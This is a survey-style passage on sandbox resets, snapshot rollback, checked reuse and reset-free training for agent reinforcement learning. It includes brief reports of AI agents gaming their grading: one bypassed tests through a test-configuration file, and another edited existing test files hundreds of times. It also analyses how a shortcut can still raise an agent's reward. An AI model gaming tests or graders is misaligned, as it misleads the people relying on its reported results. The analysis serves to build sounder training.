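In an audit of the coding runs, continuations succeeded less often when they inherited a mistake. Samanta and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, locate the first error in each failed attempt. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time when the retained text stopped before the error, compared with 16.3% when the text included it. Some of this gap may arise because errors are harder to locate in harder problems.

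Restoration was exact in these experiments because the whole state was text, which can be copied exactly. The researchers leave agents that use tools to future work. In a sandbox, copying the text restores only the record of what the agent did. Suppose the trainer returns to turn 20 and the first continuation edits a configuration file. Unless the trainer also restores the file, the second continuation starts with the edited file on disk, even though its transcript contains no edit. The trainer would then credit the effect of the edit to whatever the agent wrote in the second continuation.

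### Starting from a stored image

LEGO-RL creates a new sandbox for every attempt. It starts a container from the task's image, attaches the agent's software and the grading tools as read-only directories, runs the agent, and runs the tests. The image already holds the software that the tests need, so a score does not depend on what an outside server provides that day. Packaging the grading tools saved no time, but Du and colleagues kept the packaging to make rewards reproducible.

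Some new sandboxes do not start properly, and others run out of time. The trainer leaves these attempts out of both the group's mean and the update, because including them would penalise the agent's actions for a fault in the infrastructure. Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent software.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger platform, which DeepSeek uses for training. DSec assembles a container from read-only layers: an operating system at the bottom, the task's repository and its dependencies above that, and the agent's tools on top. A final, writable layer holds the agent's changes. A new sandbox can reuse the read-only layers with an empty writable one, so the platform does not have to copy gigabytes of unchanged files.

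A stored image may also contain leftovers. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the training environments. An agent sets up a sandbox interactively, and `pack_diff` saves the changes on disk as a snapshot from which new sandboxes can start. If the agent left a reference answer in a temporary folder, every later episode would begin with that answer, even if the platform restored the snapshot exactly. Comparing rollouts would not expose the problem, because they would all have the same answer available. DSec therefore removes leftovers from the build before it packs the snapshot, and it gives builders and training agents separate accounts.

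Even DSec, one unit of which serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, does not rebuild the environment for every task. It reuses the same containers for many short, stateless tasks, such as compiling code, with what Huang, Tang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup" between them.

### Restoring a running environment

An episode can start from a disk image, but returning to turn 20 also requires restoring the programs that were running then. *DeltaBox* explains why files and processes must be restored together. If the system restores only the files, a live process still holds in memory contents that are no longer on disk. For example, a web server that loaded the agent's edited code will keep running it after the edit is removed from disk, so a test of the server may pass because of the removed code. If the system restores only the process, its memory refers to files that have since changed.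 For example, it may hold an outdated index of a directory.

DeltaBox saves and restores the two as a pair:

1. When the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next reply, the system makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. It also makes the current writable file layer read-only and puts a new layer on top.
2. To go back, the system ends the running process, switches to the file layers recorded at that point, and starts a new process from the frozen copy.
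3. The new process receives no commands until both steps are complete.

The same mechanism can undo the side effects of grading. The system saves the state before a test, records the result, and then restores the saved state, which removes the caches and temporary files the test created.

Even inside the virtual machine, the rollback does not restore everything. According to *DeltaBox*, rollouts share the operating-system kernel and files outside the managed task repository, and the system does not save them. By that description, a package installed in a system directory would survive a rollback, as it does the two git commands.

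*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) instead copies an entire running container. Its agents operate desktop software, and one environment with a browser may have about 40 processes. The system briefly freezes the container, records its processes, open files and internal connections, and takes a snapshot of its disk. It then rebuilds the same set of processes in a new container. The two containers share physical memory at first. When either one writes to a page, the kernel gives it a private copy of that page (copy-on-write).

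Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues note that repeating the agent's earlier commands in a clean container takes extra work and may produce a different state because of timing, background activity or a different response from a remote server.

### What a full reset costs

Reported reset times range from minutes to milliseconds:

| Method | What it restores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reflashing a phone (Beechey and colleagues) | The phone's system image | Several minutes |
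| New sandbox for each attempt (Du and colleagues) | The whole container | Median 7.7 s, mean 21.6 s |
| Copying files and replaying commands (*DeltaBox*) | Files and processes, if the replay goes the same way | 14.2 s |
| Two virtual-machine snapshot systems (*DeltaBox*) | The whole virtual machine | 0.42 s and 0.64 s |
| Joint rollback (*DeltaBox*) | Repository files and the agent's process | 0.00186 s |

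The three *DeltaBox* rows come from the same set of coding tasks, while the others come from different machines and workloads.

These times matter less when episodes are long. In LEGO-RL, an average attempt took 920 seconds, and sandbox setup accounted for 2.3% of that. The slowest 1% of setups took more than 275 seconds, so Du and colleagues let other attempts proceed without waiting for them. The median setup took 1.04 seconds with a prebuilt image and 36.2 seconds when the system built the environment on the spot.

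Resets take up a larger share of training time when episodes are short. *DeltaBox* calculates the share of a training step that graphics processors spend working if they must wait for all the sandboxes to start. With 16 or 64 rollouts, it is 95–97% for DeltaBox and 47–67% for the two snapshot systems. With 64 rollouts, the model generated its output in less than four seconds, so even a delay of a few seconds was a large share of the step. On a phone, a five-minute reset after a five-minute episode would halve the number of episodes each device could run.

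Large batches also strain the network and disks. Huang, Tang and colleagues started 8,192 containers at once on ten machines. When each machine had to download complete images first, the tasks took over 60 minutes. Fetching only the data each container read cut this to about 35 minutes, the same as when every image was already on the machine.

Memory also limits how many rollouts can run at once. At 4 gigabytes per environment, 256 simultaneous rollouts need about a terabyte. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues found that a desktop environment and 16 copies of it took 10.0 gigabytes with their copy-on-write method, 12.3 gigabytes with a virtual-machine system, and 17.8 gigabytes with a standard tool that gives each copy its own memory. In a test with a shopping website, a full batch did not fit on the server with the standard tool, so the researchers had to use smaller batches. The smaller batches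 and slower copying together made the run take 2.4 times as long.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be for software inside a sandbox. A new container adds little to the expense of running a coding agent for 15 minutes.

### State outside the sandbox

The main objection to this view is that rebuilding the container does not reset the package servers, accounts or websites that episodes may still share. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes training on hundreds of real phones with live network connections and signed-in accounts. If an agent changes a setting stored in such an account, reflashing the phone does not undo the change. *DeltaBox* likewise does not undo changes on remote servers. After a rollback it can safely repeat a package download, but reversing a write to a remote database requires support from the service that runs the database.

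Shared services that agents can only read from cause less trouble, because carryover requires something that agents can write to, such as an account or a database. If agents can only download from a package server, for example, a new version of a package there causes a period effect, not carryover.

Supporters of full resets can reply that the reset can include the services too. In the shopping test, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues ran the website and its database in the same container as the browser, so each copy of the environment had its own shop. CUA-Sandbox's separate database branches have a similar effect. The platform can also block services that a task does not need. DSec, for example, sets network rules for each sandbox and can allow one package server while denying another.

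Live commercial apps are harder to include in a resettable environment, because a training team cannot copy the companies' servers. Once a live shop has accepted an order, it can only cancel it, and the cancelled order may still appear in the account's history. *PhoneWorld* (2026) builds mock Android apps from screenshots and recordings of real ones. The mock apps reproduce only the pages, navigation and changes of state that the tasks need, and the trainer can reset them, for example by returning a mock shop to its opening stock after every episode. *PhoneWorld* finds that they work best as a supplement to experience with real apps. *PhoneBuddy* also combines mock and real apps, on the grounds that no single environment is both easy to reset and faithful to a real phone.

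## The case for reusing environments and checking them

Rebuilding a sandbox replaces everything in it, although the agent has usually changed very little. In *DeltaBox*'s coding runs, a single step altered about 0.005% of the filesystem and 12% of process memory on average. Supporters of reuse argue that a trainer can therefore keep the sandbox if it first finds and undoes the last episode's changes. The reset is good enough if the sandbox then gives the same score that a new one would have given.

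The best-documented case is Sandman, Amazon's sandbox service. It offers checked reuse, which means reusing a sandbox only after comparing its state with a recorded baseline and restoring it to that baseline. Yan and colleagues apply this only to grading sandboxes, where the trainer runs the tests on an agent's finished patch. Each agent still works in a fresh sandbox, so leftover state can make a reward wrong but can't change the conditions the agent practises in.

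### What the check covers

The two git commands leave everything outside the repository untouched, and they can also miss changes inside it. According to the Git manual, `git clean` by default keeps files that the project has marked as ignored, such as compiled code, and skips any other repository nested inside this one. It also starts from the current directory, so running it in a subfolder leaves the rest of the repository unchanged. Neither command restores Git's settings or its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically.

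Sandman records its baseline when it creates a grading sandbox. Yan and colleagues chose what to record based on the changes they had seen grading runs make. The baseline covers the repository with its settings and hooks, the metadata of installed packages, selected files in the system, home and temporary directories, environment settings, the time zone and running processes. After a grading run, Sandman compares the sandbox with the baseline, restores what differs and checks again. Recording the baseline takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and the median check took 0.23 to 0.51 seconds.

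The standard check skips shared memory and any installed file more than two directory levels down. An optional deep mode includes both. Neither mode checks directory permissions or extended file attributes. If a grading run edited a source file deep inside an installed package without changing the package's metadata, the standard check would not detect the edit.

Sandman deletes a sandbox if the restoration or the second check fails, and it reuses each sandbox at most eight times. A leftover that the check misses can therefore affect no more than eight later gradings. Sandman also retires a sandbox if a grading produces no verdict, or one that contradicts an earlier verdict for the same patch and tests. This rule uses grading results, so it can catch a fault that nobody thought to include in the baseline.

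### The planted-leftovers test

Yan and colleagues tested the check by planting leftovers. They used 86 tasks and ran 787 gradings in each arm, mixing real patches with the planted changes. With a plain reset between gradings, 64 outcomes were wrong, including all 60 that followed a planted change. With checked reuse, none were wrong. Those 60 errors confirm that the planted leftovers were harmful enough for a fair test. Because the researchers chose what to plant, the results don't measure how often a plain reset goes wrong in ordinary training.

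Seeing no failures in 86 tasks does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose checked reuse would give a wrong outcome on a proportion p of all such tasks. The chance that 86 independent tasks show no failure is then (1 − p)⁸⁶. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{86}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/86}\approx 0.034$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has had the side effect being studied. They warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless. If checked reuse failed on 3.4% of tasks, one in twenty tests of this size would still find no failures.

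The bound is a proportion of tasks. Calculating it from the 787 gradings instead of the 86 tasks would give 0.38%, but gradings of the same task are not independent. They use the same image and tests, so if the check misses something on one, it will probably miss it on the others. A tighter bound needs more tasks, and 299 without a failure would lower it to 1%. However many tasks the test includes, the bound applies only to the kinds of leftovers that the researchers planted.

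### Reuse during training

Yan and colleagues also measured reuse with leftovers that arose naturally. In three pairs of training runs, they compared checked reuse with a pool of prepared, single-use sandboxes. They also repeated gradings in separate sandboxes, and the scores matched for 3,642 of the 3,646 gradings done in reused sandboxes. One mismatch came from a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code. The other three came from a single sandbox with an unexplained fault in pytest, the program that runs the tests.

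No disagreement was traced to leftover state. However, none of the 86 tasks in these runs was known to be sensitive to reuse, and no arm used a plain reset. The result supports the accuracy of checked reuse on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the check was necessary.

The check forced a fresh sandbox much more often on some tasks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, it did so in 8 of 64,199 checks. On SWE-Gym, another set, it did so in 593 of 2,505 (23.7%), mostly because grading had rebuilt files or altered package metadata. Many of those changes may have been harmless, but comparing a sandbox with a baseline can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Extending the check to more of the system would catch more leftovers but also discard more usable sandboxes.

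Even a correct comparison with the baseline misses a defect that the baseline already contains. The incident list that Yan and colleagues published appears to include the sandbox with the pytest fault. It was defective before its first use, so Sandman recorded the defect as part of the normal state. Sandman then reused the sandbox three times, and four wrong zero scores followed. Nobody found the cause, because the sandbox was deleted before anyone could inspect it. If each sandbox had been used only once, this one could have spoiled at most one grading.

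If four rollouts in a group of eight should pass but one of them wrongly receives a zero, its advantage falls from +0.5 to −0.375, and the update discourages a correct solution.

The rule about contradictory verdicts is meant to catch sandboxes like this one. Yan and colleagues tested the rule by replaying 69,812 recorded gradings. In the replay, it retired two of three faulty sandboxes early and prevented three wrong scores, while increasing the number of sandboxes created for SWE-Gym by 0.12%. It also retired three healthy sandboxes by mistake, after flaky tests changed their results. A stricter version retired 135 healthy sandboxes and increased the number created by 18.7%.

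The rule has no effect when a patch is new, because there is no earlier verdict to contradict. Flaky tests also limit how strict the rule can be. Gruber (2021) estimates in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* that it would take 170 reruns on average to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky. One contradictory result is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is at fault.

### Effects on learning and cost

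Accurate scores are a means to better training, so Yan and colleagues also measured the trained models directly. They ran six pairs of training runs, each 150 steps long, and fixed the analysis in advance. In each pair, one run graded patches in fresh sandboxes and the other used a package of changes that included checked reuse. They then gave every trained model eight attempts at each of 112 tasks it had not trained on.

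Models trained with the package solved 46.1% on average and the others solved 48.4%, a difference of −2.33 percentage points (95% interval −4.22 to −0.43). Those trained with the package did worse in five of the six pairs and tied in the other. The evidence is weaker than the interval alone suggests, because an exact test, which compares the result with every way of reversing the signs of the differences, gives p = 0.0625, the smallest value that five non-zero differences can produce.

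The experiment cannot isolate reuse as the cause, because the package changed several things. Besides reusing grading sandboxes, it added authentication to them and removed three training tasks that had failed a validity check. Those tasks supplied 2.5% of the graded rewards in the other arm. The package also capped its pool at 32 sandboxes, and about half of its gradings waited a median of 38.6 seconds for a new one. Amazon's trainer updates the model while other rollouts are still running, so such delays can change which rollouts enter each update.

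Wrong rewards from leftover state are a less likely explanation than these other changes. Yan and colleagues took every grading done under sandbox reuse and repeated it in a fresh sandbox. The results disagreed four times. Each disagreement involved a flaky test, and one came from a sandbox that had never been used before.

The measured benefit of reuse was modest. In the three-pair comparison, reuse cut the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% (95% interval 22 to 36%), but training steps were not detectably faster (change of +3.0 seconds per step, interval −15.5 to +21.6). In a separate experiment, preparing sandboxes in advance had already reduced the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, which left reuse little time to save. Reused sandboxes also sit idle between gradings. In replays of recorded workloads, they took up 2 to 60% more sandbox-hours than prepared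 sandboxes used only once.

Amazon leaves reuse off by default. Reuse may still be worthwhile on a busy cluster, because creating each sandbox uses services that other jobs need, and a burst of requests at Amazon once disrupted those jobs. For coding tasks like these, training takes about as long with checked reuse as with fresh sandboxes.

### Reusing the software but not the state

The savings are larger when the environment is a website or a desktop, because starting the software takes much of the time and memory. In *CUA-Sandbox*, environments share running software but keep their state private. A reset replaces an environment's old state with a new one instead of cleaning it up.

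The system stores an environment's changeable state in what it calls a capsule, and handles three kinds differently:

- Databases and user files consist of a shared read-only original plus a private record of the environment's changes.
- Caches and search indexes have a separate area for each environment, and the system can rebuild them when that costs less than copying.
- Temporary items, such as the connection to a display, are created anew whenever the environment becomes active.

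A table links each environment to its own capsule, and the shared software checks this table for every action. To reset an environment, the system stops accepting new requests for it, waits for current ones to finish, prepares a clean capsule and switches the whole table over in one step. Without the wait, a delayed request from the old episode could write to the new one.

In 100 stress-test trials, this procedure never mixed old and new state, whereas switching over immediately mixed them every time. By the formula used above, no failures in 100 independent trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.0%.

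With eight environments running at once, *CUA-Sandbox* reports these changes from a separate Docker setup for each environment:

| | Environments completed per second | Memory per environment | Added storage per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 0.116 → 0.258 | 2,103 → 464 MiB | 6,757 → 13 MiB |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 0.291 → 0.895 | 2,654 → 837 MiB | 63 → 29 MiB |

For VisualWebArena, which adds tasks involving images, the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for the same setting. The main text reports 6.2 times the throughput and a 9.2-fold reduction in memory use, while the appendix implies about 4.3 and 1.7. The gain on individual operations also varies. Resets were 7.3 times as fast for a copy of Reddit but only 1.03 times as fast for one of the shops.

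A separate test indicates that most of the memory saving comes from sharing the software. Eight web environments needed 13,882 MiB when each ran its own copy and 3,261 MiB when they shared one running copy. Both setups stored private changes in the same way.

The evidence that the environments remain separate is weaker. *CUA-Sandbox* relies partly on task success, which was higher than with Docker in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the differences were below 3.5 points, but one model's OSWorld score rose from 24.4% to 34.4%. If the two systems behaved identically, Docker should have scored higher in some of the twelve. The difference may arise because unresolved environment errors count as failures, which would favour the more reliable system. But leftover state can also raise scores, and success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

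The test of state outside the database used a task that only reads data, so it could not show whether writes stay private. The paper acknowledges this and recommends testing more varied changes and longer tasks. It also states that the design depends mainly on someone listing every changeable resource a task uses and connecting each one to the right capsule. If a resource cannot be shared safely, the environment gets a private copy, which reduces the savings and works only for resources the designers know about.

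### Changes that nobody listed

Sandman's baseline also depends on a list, and one incident showed that it can miss changes even to listed items. Some task images contain repository files that already differ from the official version. An early check used only Git's report of whether a file was modified. If a grading run edited one of these files again, Git reported the same status before and after, so the check missed the edit. Yan and colleagues fixed this by recording a fingerprint of each file's contents and restoring its exact bytes. They found that the fault had not changed any rewards, but in a later run, 6 of the 23 tasks had images with already modified files.

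Tests can leave behind state that changes the results of other tests. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) describes "polluters", which alter shared state, and "victims", which pass alone but fail after a polluter has run. Other tests pass only if an earlier test has set up something they need. In a grading sandbox, polluters would cause undeserved failures, and setup left by earlier tests would cause undeserved passes.

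Gruber examined 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects and found 7,571 flaky ones. Of these, 59% depended on the order in which the tests ran, which is about one in 200 of all the tests examined. Some of these order-dependent tests could not cause carryover between gradings, because state held in a test program's memory disappears when the program exits.

Lists of known causes can also be badly incomplete. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) found 55 order-dependent tests in ten projects. Shared files, a cause already known from other programming languages, accounted for 13 of the tests. The other 42 resulted from shared state in mocks (stand-ins for real components), a cause that earlier research had not reported.

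A simple model shows how much each kind of test can reveal about unlisted leftovers. It is worked out here, not taken from the Sandman paper. For each kind of leftover j, let p_j be the chance that it is present after a grading, d_j the chance that the check catches it, and w_j the chance that it changes the next verdict if it stays. When leftovers are rare, the share of reused gradings with a wrong score is roughly

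$$\sum_j p_j\,(1-d_j)\,w_j$$

Planting leftovers measures d_j only for the kinds planted. For a kind nobody thought of, d_j may be zero, and the planted test would not reveal it. Repeating ordinary gradings in fresh sandboxes measures the whole sum, whatever the cause. Suppose an unlisted leftover follows one grading in 200 and changes the next verdict half the time. It would spoil 0.25% of reused gradings, causing about nine disagreements among Amazon's 3,646. The researchers found no disagreements of this sort, so leftovers that common are unlikely on those tasks. A kind a hundred times rarer would cause 0.09 disagreements on average and would probably go unseen.

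Restoring a snapshot, as *DeltaBox* does after a test, doesn't require such a list, but someone still has to decide how much of the system the snapshot covers.

Amazon's reuse of sandboxes also puts related rollouts in the same sandbox. Each task has its own image, and each grading sandbox serves only one image, so the next patch in a reused sandbox always belongs to the same task and may belong to the same group. If a patch's code left something behind that the check missed, and this made the next patch from its group fail, the failure would lower the group baseline and could increase the first rollout's advantage. Yan and colleagues report no such case, although an earlier agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests in its own grading. A trainer could remove this incentive by never grading two rollouts from one group in the same sandbox, but leftovers could still affect scores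 in other groups.

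## The case for training without resets

Full resets and checked reuse are both meant to keep earlier episodes from affecting later ones. Supporters of training without resets doubt that this is the right goal, because a deployed agent rarely gets a clean start. A household robot finds the kitchen as it left it, and a coding assistant may handle several requests in a session that still holds its old files and conversation. On this view, an agent has to learn to handle leftover state.

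An agent gets the wrong practice if it trains in clean sandboxes and will work on used machines, or the reverse. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) separates two goals. In its deployment setting, the agent trains without resets and then takes a test that begins from a standard starting state. In its continuing setting, there is no separate test, and the agent is judged by its average reward over its whole lifetime. The case for persistence is stronger in the continuing setting, because the agent has to work with whatever its earlier actions left behind.

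### Robots that reset themselves

The idea comes from robotics, where a person often has to put the objects back after each attempt. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return everything to the starting state. Before each forward action, the system estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over immediately. A hard reset happens only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. On a simulated puck-pushing task, this method learned somewhat more slowly than training with a hard reset after every episode, but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets.

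Simply leaving out the resets did not work. When the task was to catch a ball in a cup, an agent without a reset policy kept the ball there once it was in, because that earned the maximum reward. It therefore got no practice at catching.

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) argues that natural environments have no reset mechanism, and asks what kind of environment makes learning possible without one. In one of the paper's grid games, the agent gathers ingredients for a salad. Agents trained without resets often got stuck in corners and solved none of the test tasks, while agents trained with resets solved 12%. Having ingredients keep growing at random places during training helped more than resets did, raising the figures to 70% without resets and 95% with them. All the tests used the original, unchanging game.

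Later researchers looked for better ways to set up the next attempt. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains the reset policy to return to the states that appear in demonstrations of the task. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes other approaches, such as choosing tasks so that finishing one sets up another, or having a second robot reset the scene. Its own system uses vision-language models to run the training loop.

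Recent results are mixed. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) took two robot models pretrained on large sets of demonstrations and trained them further on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks, with four tasks sharing each scene. Both models reached 65% success with a reset after every task. They reached 37% and 25% with a reset after every four tasks, and 0% and 2% with a reset after every 32. Objects scattered as the tasks went on and eventually left the arm's reach. Every attempt then earned zero reward, so the models had nothing to learn from.

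Returning the arm to its usual position between tasks helped and needed no human. Adding a script that reset the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised one model's success from 14% to 64% on the schedule with the fewest resets. A learned reset policy in the style of *Leave no Trace* did no better than scheduled resets alone. The script also did best when every method was limited to 1,000 resets. But it reads object positions directly from the simulator, so a real robot would need another way to detect out-of-reach objects.

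*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) explains why agents without resets get stuck. If every episode carries at least some fixed risk of an irreversible mistake, an agent that is never reset will eventually make one. With a 1% risk per episode, the chance of avoiding such a mistake is 37% over 100 episodes and 0.7% over 500.

In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's experiments, a simulated arm moves an object to a goal on a table. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, and stayed at zero for agents trained with them. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but none ended up out of reach, so the earlier losses were due to irreversibility and not the difficulty of the task. An agent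 can sometimes learn to avoid getting trapped. In a simpler navigation task, one method that planned ahead got trapped while exploring but eventually found a safe route.

For a software agent, the closest equivalent to the object on the floor is a change outside the sandbox, such as a sent email.

### Assistants that keep their history

The fullest study of persistence in software agents is *No Reset*. Froger and colleagues ran existing tests in long continuous sessions and compared the results with ordinary runs, where each task starts fresh. Both used the same tasks and graders.

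In GAIA2, a personal assistant works on a simulated smartphone with email, messaging, calendar and contacts. Froger and colleagues arranged its tasks into 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks each. The conversation, the agent's memory, its files and the state of the apps persist from one task to the next, so the agent's mistakes carry forward. The researchers ordered the tasks so that doing one correctly never makes a later one impossible, and dropped 65 of the 160 tasks in the Execution set because they did not fit such an order.

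In SWE-Bench Pro, a coding agent resolves up to 40 issues in a row from one repository. The test covers 420 issues from 11 repositories. The conversation and the agent's home directory persist between tasks, but before each task the system removes the agent's earlier code edits by cleaning the repository and checking out the version in which the issue arose. Any loss in performance from earlier tasks therefore comes from the conversation or from what the agent saved in its home directory.

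Froger and colleagues tested three large models, running each GAIA2 task five times and each SWE-Bench Pro task three times. The table gives results in percent, from fresh sessions to continuous ones:

| | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average success** | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 |
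| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 |
| **Tasks solved in every run** | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 70.0 → 68.8 | 67.4 → 61.1 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 → 81.2 | 47.4 → 33.7 | 44.5 → 36.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 58.8 → 42.5 | 38.9 → 30.5 | 41.2 → 30.5 |

Average success across the three sets fell slightly for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and by 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Only DeepSeek v4 Pro's drops on Search and SWE-Bench Pro have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

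Consistency fell in eight of the nine comparisons, even where the average success rate did not. This can happen when successes are spread more evenly across tasks. If one task succeeds in all three runs and another in only one, the average is the same as when both succeed in two, but in the second case neither task is solved every time. Differing starting states would produce this pattern, because every run of a task begins from the same state in fresh sessions but inherits a different history in continuous ones. Froger and colleagues did not separate this cause from others, such as reduced effort or the loss of detail when the software summarises old conversation, and they give no intervals for the consistency figures.

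All three models produced 20 to 60% fewer output tokens in continuous sessions than in fresh ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, they also inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly avoided unnecessary work, since they had already explored the repository, but DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

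Agents wrote scripts, without being asked, to avoid reading long lists into the conversation. This could lead to errors, as with the script that stopped at 130 contacts. One Opus 4.6 agent wrote a safer script that kept requesting contacts until it had the total number the phone reported.

When Froger and colleagues raised the limit on old conversation from 200,000 tokens to a million, all three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points below its score in fresh sessions. The researchers conclude that agents need training inside long sessions.

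### Training inside a long session

Their method, Sequential RL or Seq-RL, works as follows:

1. The untrained version of the model works through a sequence of GAIA2-style tasks until the session exceeds roughly 100,000 tokens. The system saves the whole session, including the state of the environment. Only about a quarter of the tasks in these histories succeeded, so they contain plenty of mistakes.
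2. From that saved point, the model produces eight separate continuations. Each works through the same six further tasks with no reset between them.
3. The trainer scores each task and updates the model only on the tokens it produced during those six tasks. The saved history stays frozen.

The reward for each task mixes its own result with the results of later tasks in the same continuation. If r_i is the score of task i, the training reward is

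$$R_i=\beta\,r_i+(1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j,\qquad \beta=0.85$$

The last task has no successors, so its reward is its own score. The score r_i is mostly success or failure, with 15% of the weight on how closely the agent's changes to the apps match the correct ones.

Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 9,600 tasks. To see which parts of the method mattered, they also trained versions without the saved history, without the six-task sequences, and without either. The table shows average success in percent, again from fresh sessions to continuous ones:

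| | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 91.4 → 87.9 | 86.1 → 84.4 | 45.8 → 25.6 |
| Single tasks | 92.1 → 87.9 | 88.6 → 82.1 | 46.3 → 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a saved history | 92.8 → 92.1 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 47.6 → 41.3 |
| Six-task sequences, no saved history | 92.8 → 90.1 | 88.2 → 85.1 | 47.6 → 36.9 |
| Seq-RL (both) | 92.8 → 92.5 | 87.2 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 42.0 |

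The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most striking because the training included no software engineering and used different agent software. Seq-RL raised success in continuous sessions by 16.4 points, with gains in all 11 repositories. The share of issues solved in every run rose from 14.0% to 28.8%. The model also averaged 2.7 turns of testing per issue, up from 1.1. Ordinary training on single tasks did not reduce the problem.

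Most of the gain came from the saved history. Training on single tasks after a long history came within 1.2 points of Seq-RL on every set, well inside the margin of error. The six-task sequences mainly reduced token use, with the Seq-RL model producing 21 to 41% fewer output tokens than the model trained on single tasks after a history. The long sessions took more compute to train on, about 25,000 GPU-hours for Seq-RL compared with 15,000 for single tasks. The study covers only one model.

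### Credit for later tasks

Seq-RL rewards each episode partly for the results of later ones, which is called downstream credit. Froger and colleagues tested whether this helped by setting β to 1, so that each task's reward counted only its own result. Success in continuous sessions fell from 92.5% to 90.1% on Search, from 86.3% to 84.6% on Execution and from 42.0% to 39.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The intervals overlap on all three, and the researchers call this limited evidence.

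The effect may be small because later tasks get so little weight. The first task's training reward gives its own score a weight of 0.85 and each later score a weight of 0.03, whereas maximizing total reward requires equal weights. For example, the agent that stops a database service raises its own task's score by 0.1 and lowers the next task's score by 0.3. Its training reward under Seq-RL's formula still rises, by 0.076 if it takes this shortcut in the first task and by 0.04 if it does so in the fifth.

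The baseline weakens the credit further. Seq-RL uses one baseline for all 48 rewards that share a saved history (eight continuations of six tasks), weighted by the number of tokens each task produced. This average includes the later tasks in the agent's own continuation. Suppose an action in the first task, such as saving an accurate script, raises the score of each of the five later tasks by 0.1. The first task's reward rises by 0.015, but the five later rewards rise by 0.1 each, so the baseline rises by 0.0107 if every task has the same number of tokens. The action's advantage therefore rises by only 0.0043. With β at 1, it would fall by 0.0104, so training would slightly discourage the action. These figures come from applying the earlier analysis of group baselines to Seq-RL's published formulas; Froger and colleagues do not report them.

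Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, give later tasks more weight. Each task's return is the equal-weight average of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks, so in a sequence of four, the first task's return would weight each reward at 0.25. The baseline for a task averages only the returns at the same position across all rollouts, including its own, so it doesn't include later tasks' rewards separately.

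In one of their training games, the agent crosses a frozen lake using four keys, and the direction each key moves it changes from one environment to the next. All the tasks in a sequence share the same key directions, and the model writes itself a hint between tasks. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 18% to 45% on a task with no hint, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth task of a sequence. These figures do not separate the effect of downstream credit from that of the rest of the method, but they show that a model can learn to gather information for later tasks when the tasks require it. Each of Froger and colleagues' tasks can be solved on its own, so there was less to gain from passing anything on.

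### Phones that keep their state

Beechey and colleagues kept phone state between episodes in Darwin Mobile Agent partly to save time. They also consider leftover state a feature of the environment and expect agents that train with it to become more robust.

Their periodic hard resets stop leftover state from building up and making a small set of tasks trivial. For example, if the task is to switch on a setting that the agent already switched on in an earlier episode, it has nothing left to do.

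Their system also lets a task include its own setup and teardown phases. The agent first creates whatever the task needs, such as a file, then carries out the main instruction, and finally removes what it created. It must complete each phase before starting the next. Cleanup is then part of the agent's job, much as it was for robots in *Leave no Trace*, but an agent that runs out of steps can still leave behind what it created when the next task starts.

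Beechey and colleagues compared this arrangement with standard resets on eight tasks and 16 cloud phones. One task had a setup phase and four had a teardown phase. The agent got better at setup and teardown as training went on, and its success on the main instructions was about the same under both arrangements. They measured success during training, so the results don't show whether persistence makes an agent more robust on an unfamiliar phone.

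### Learning to rely on leftovers

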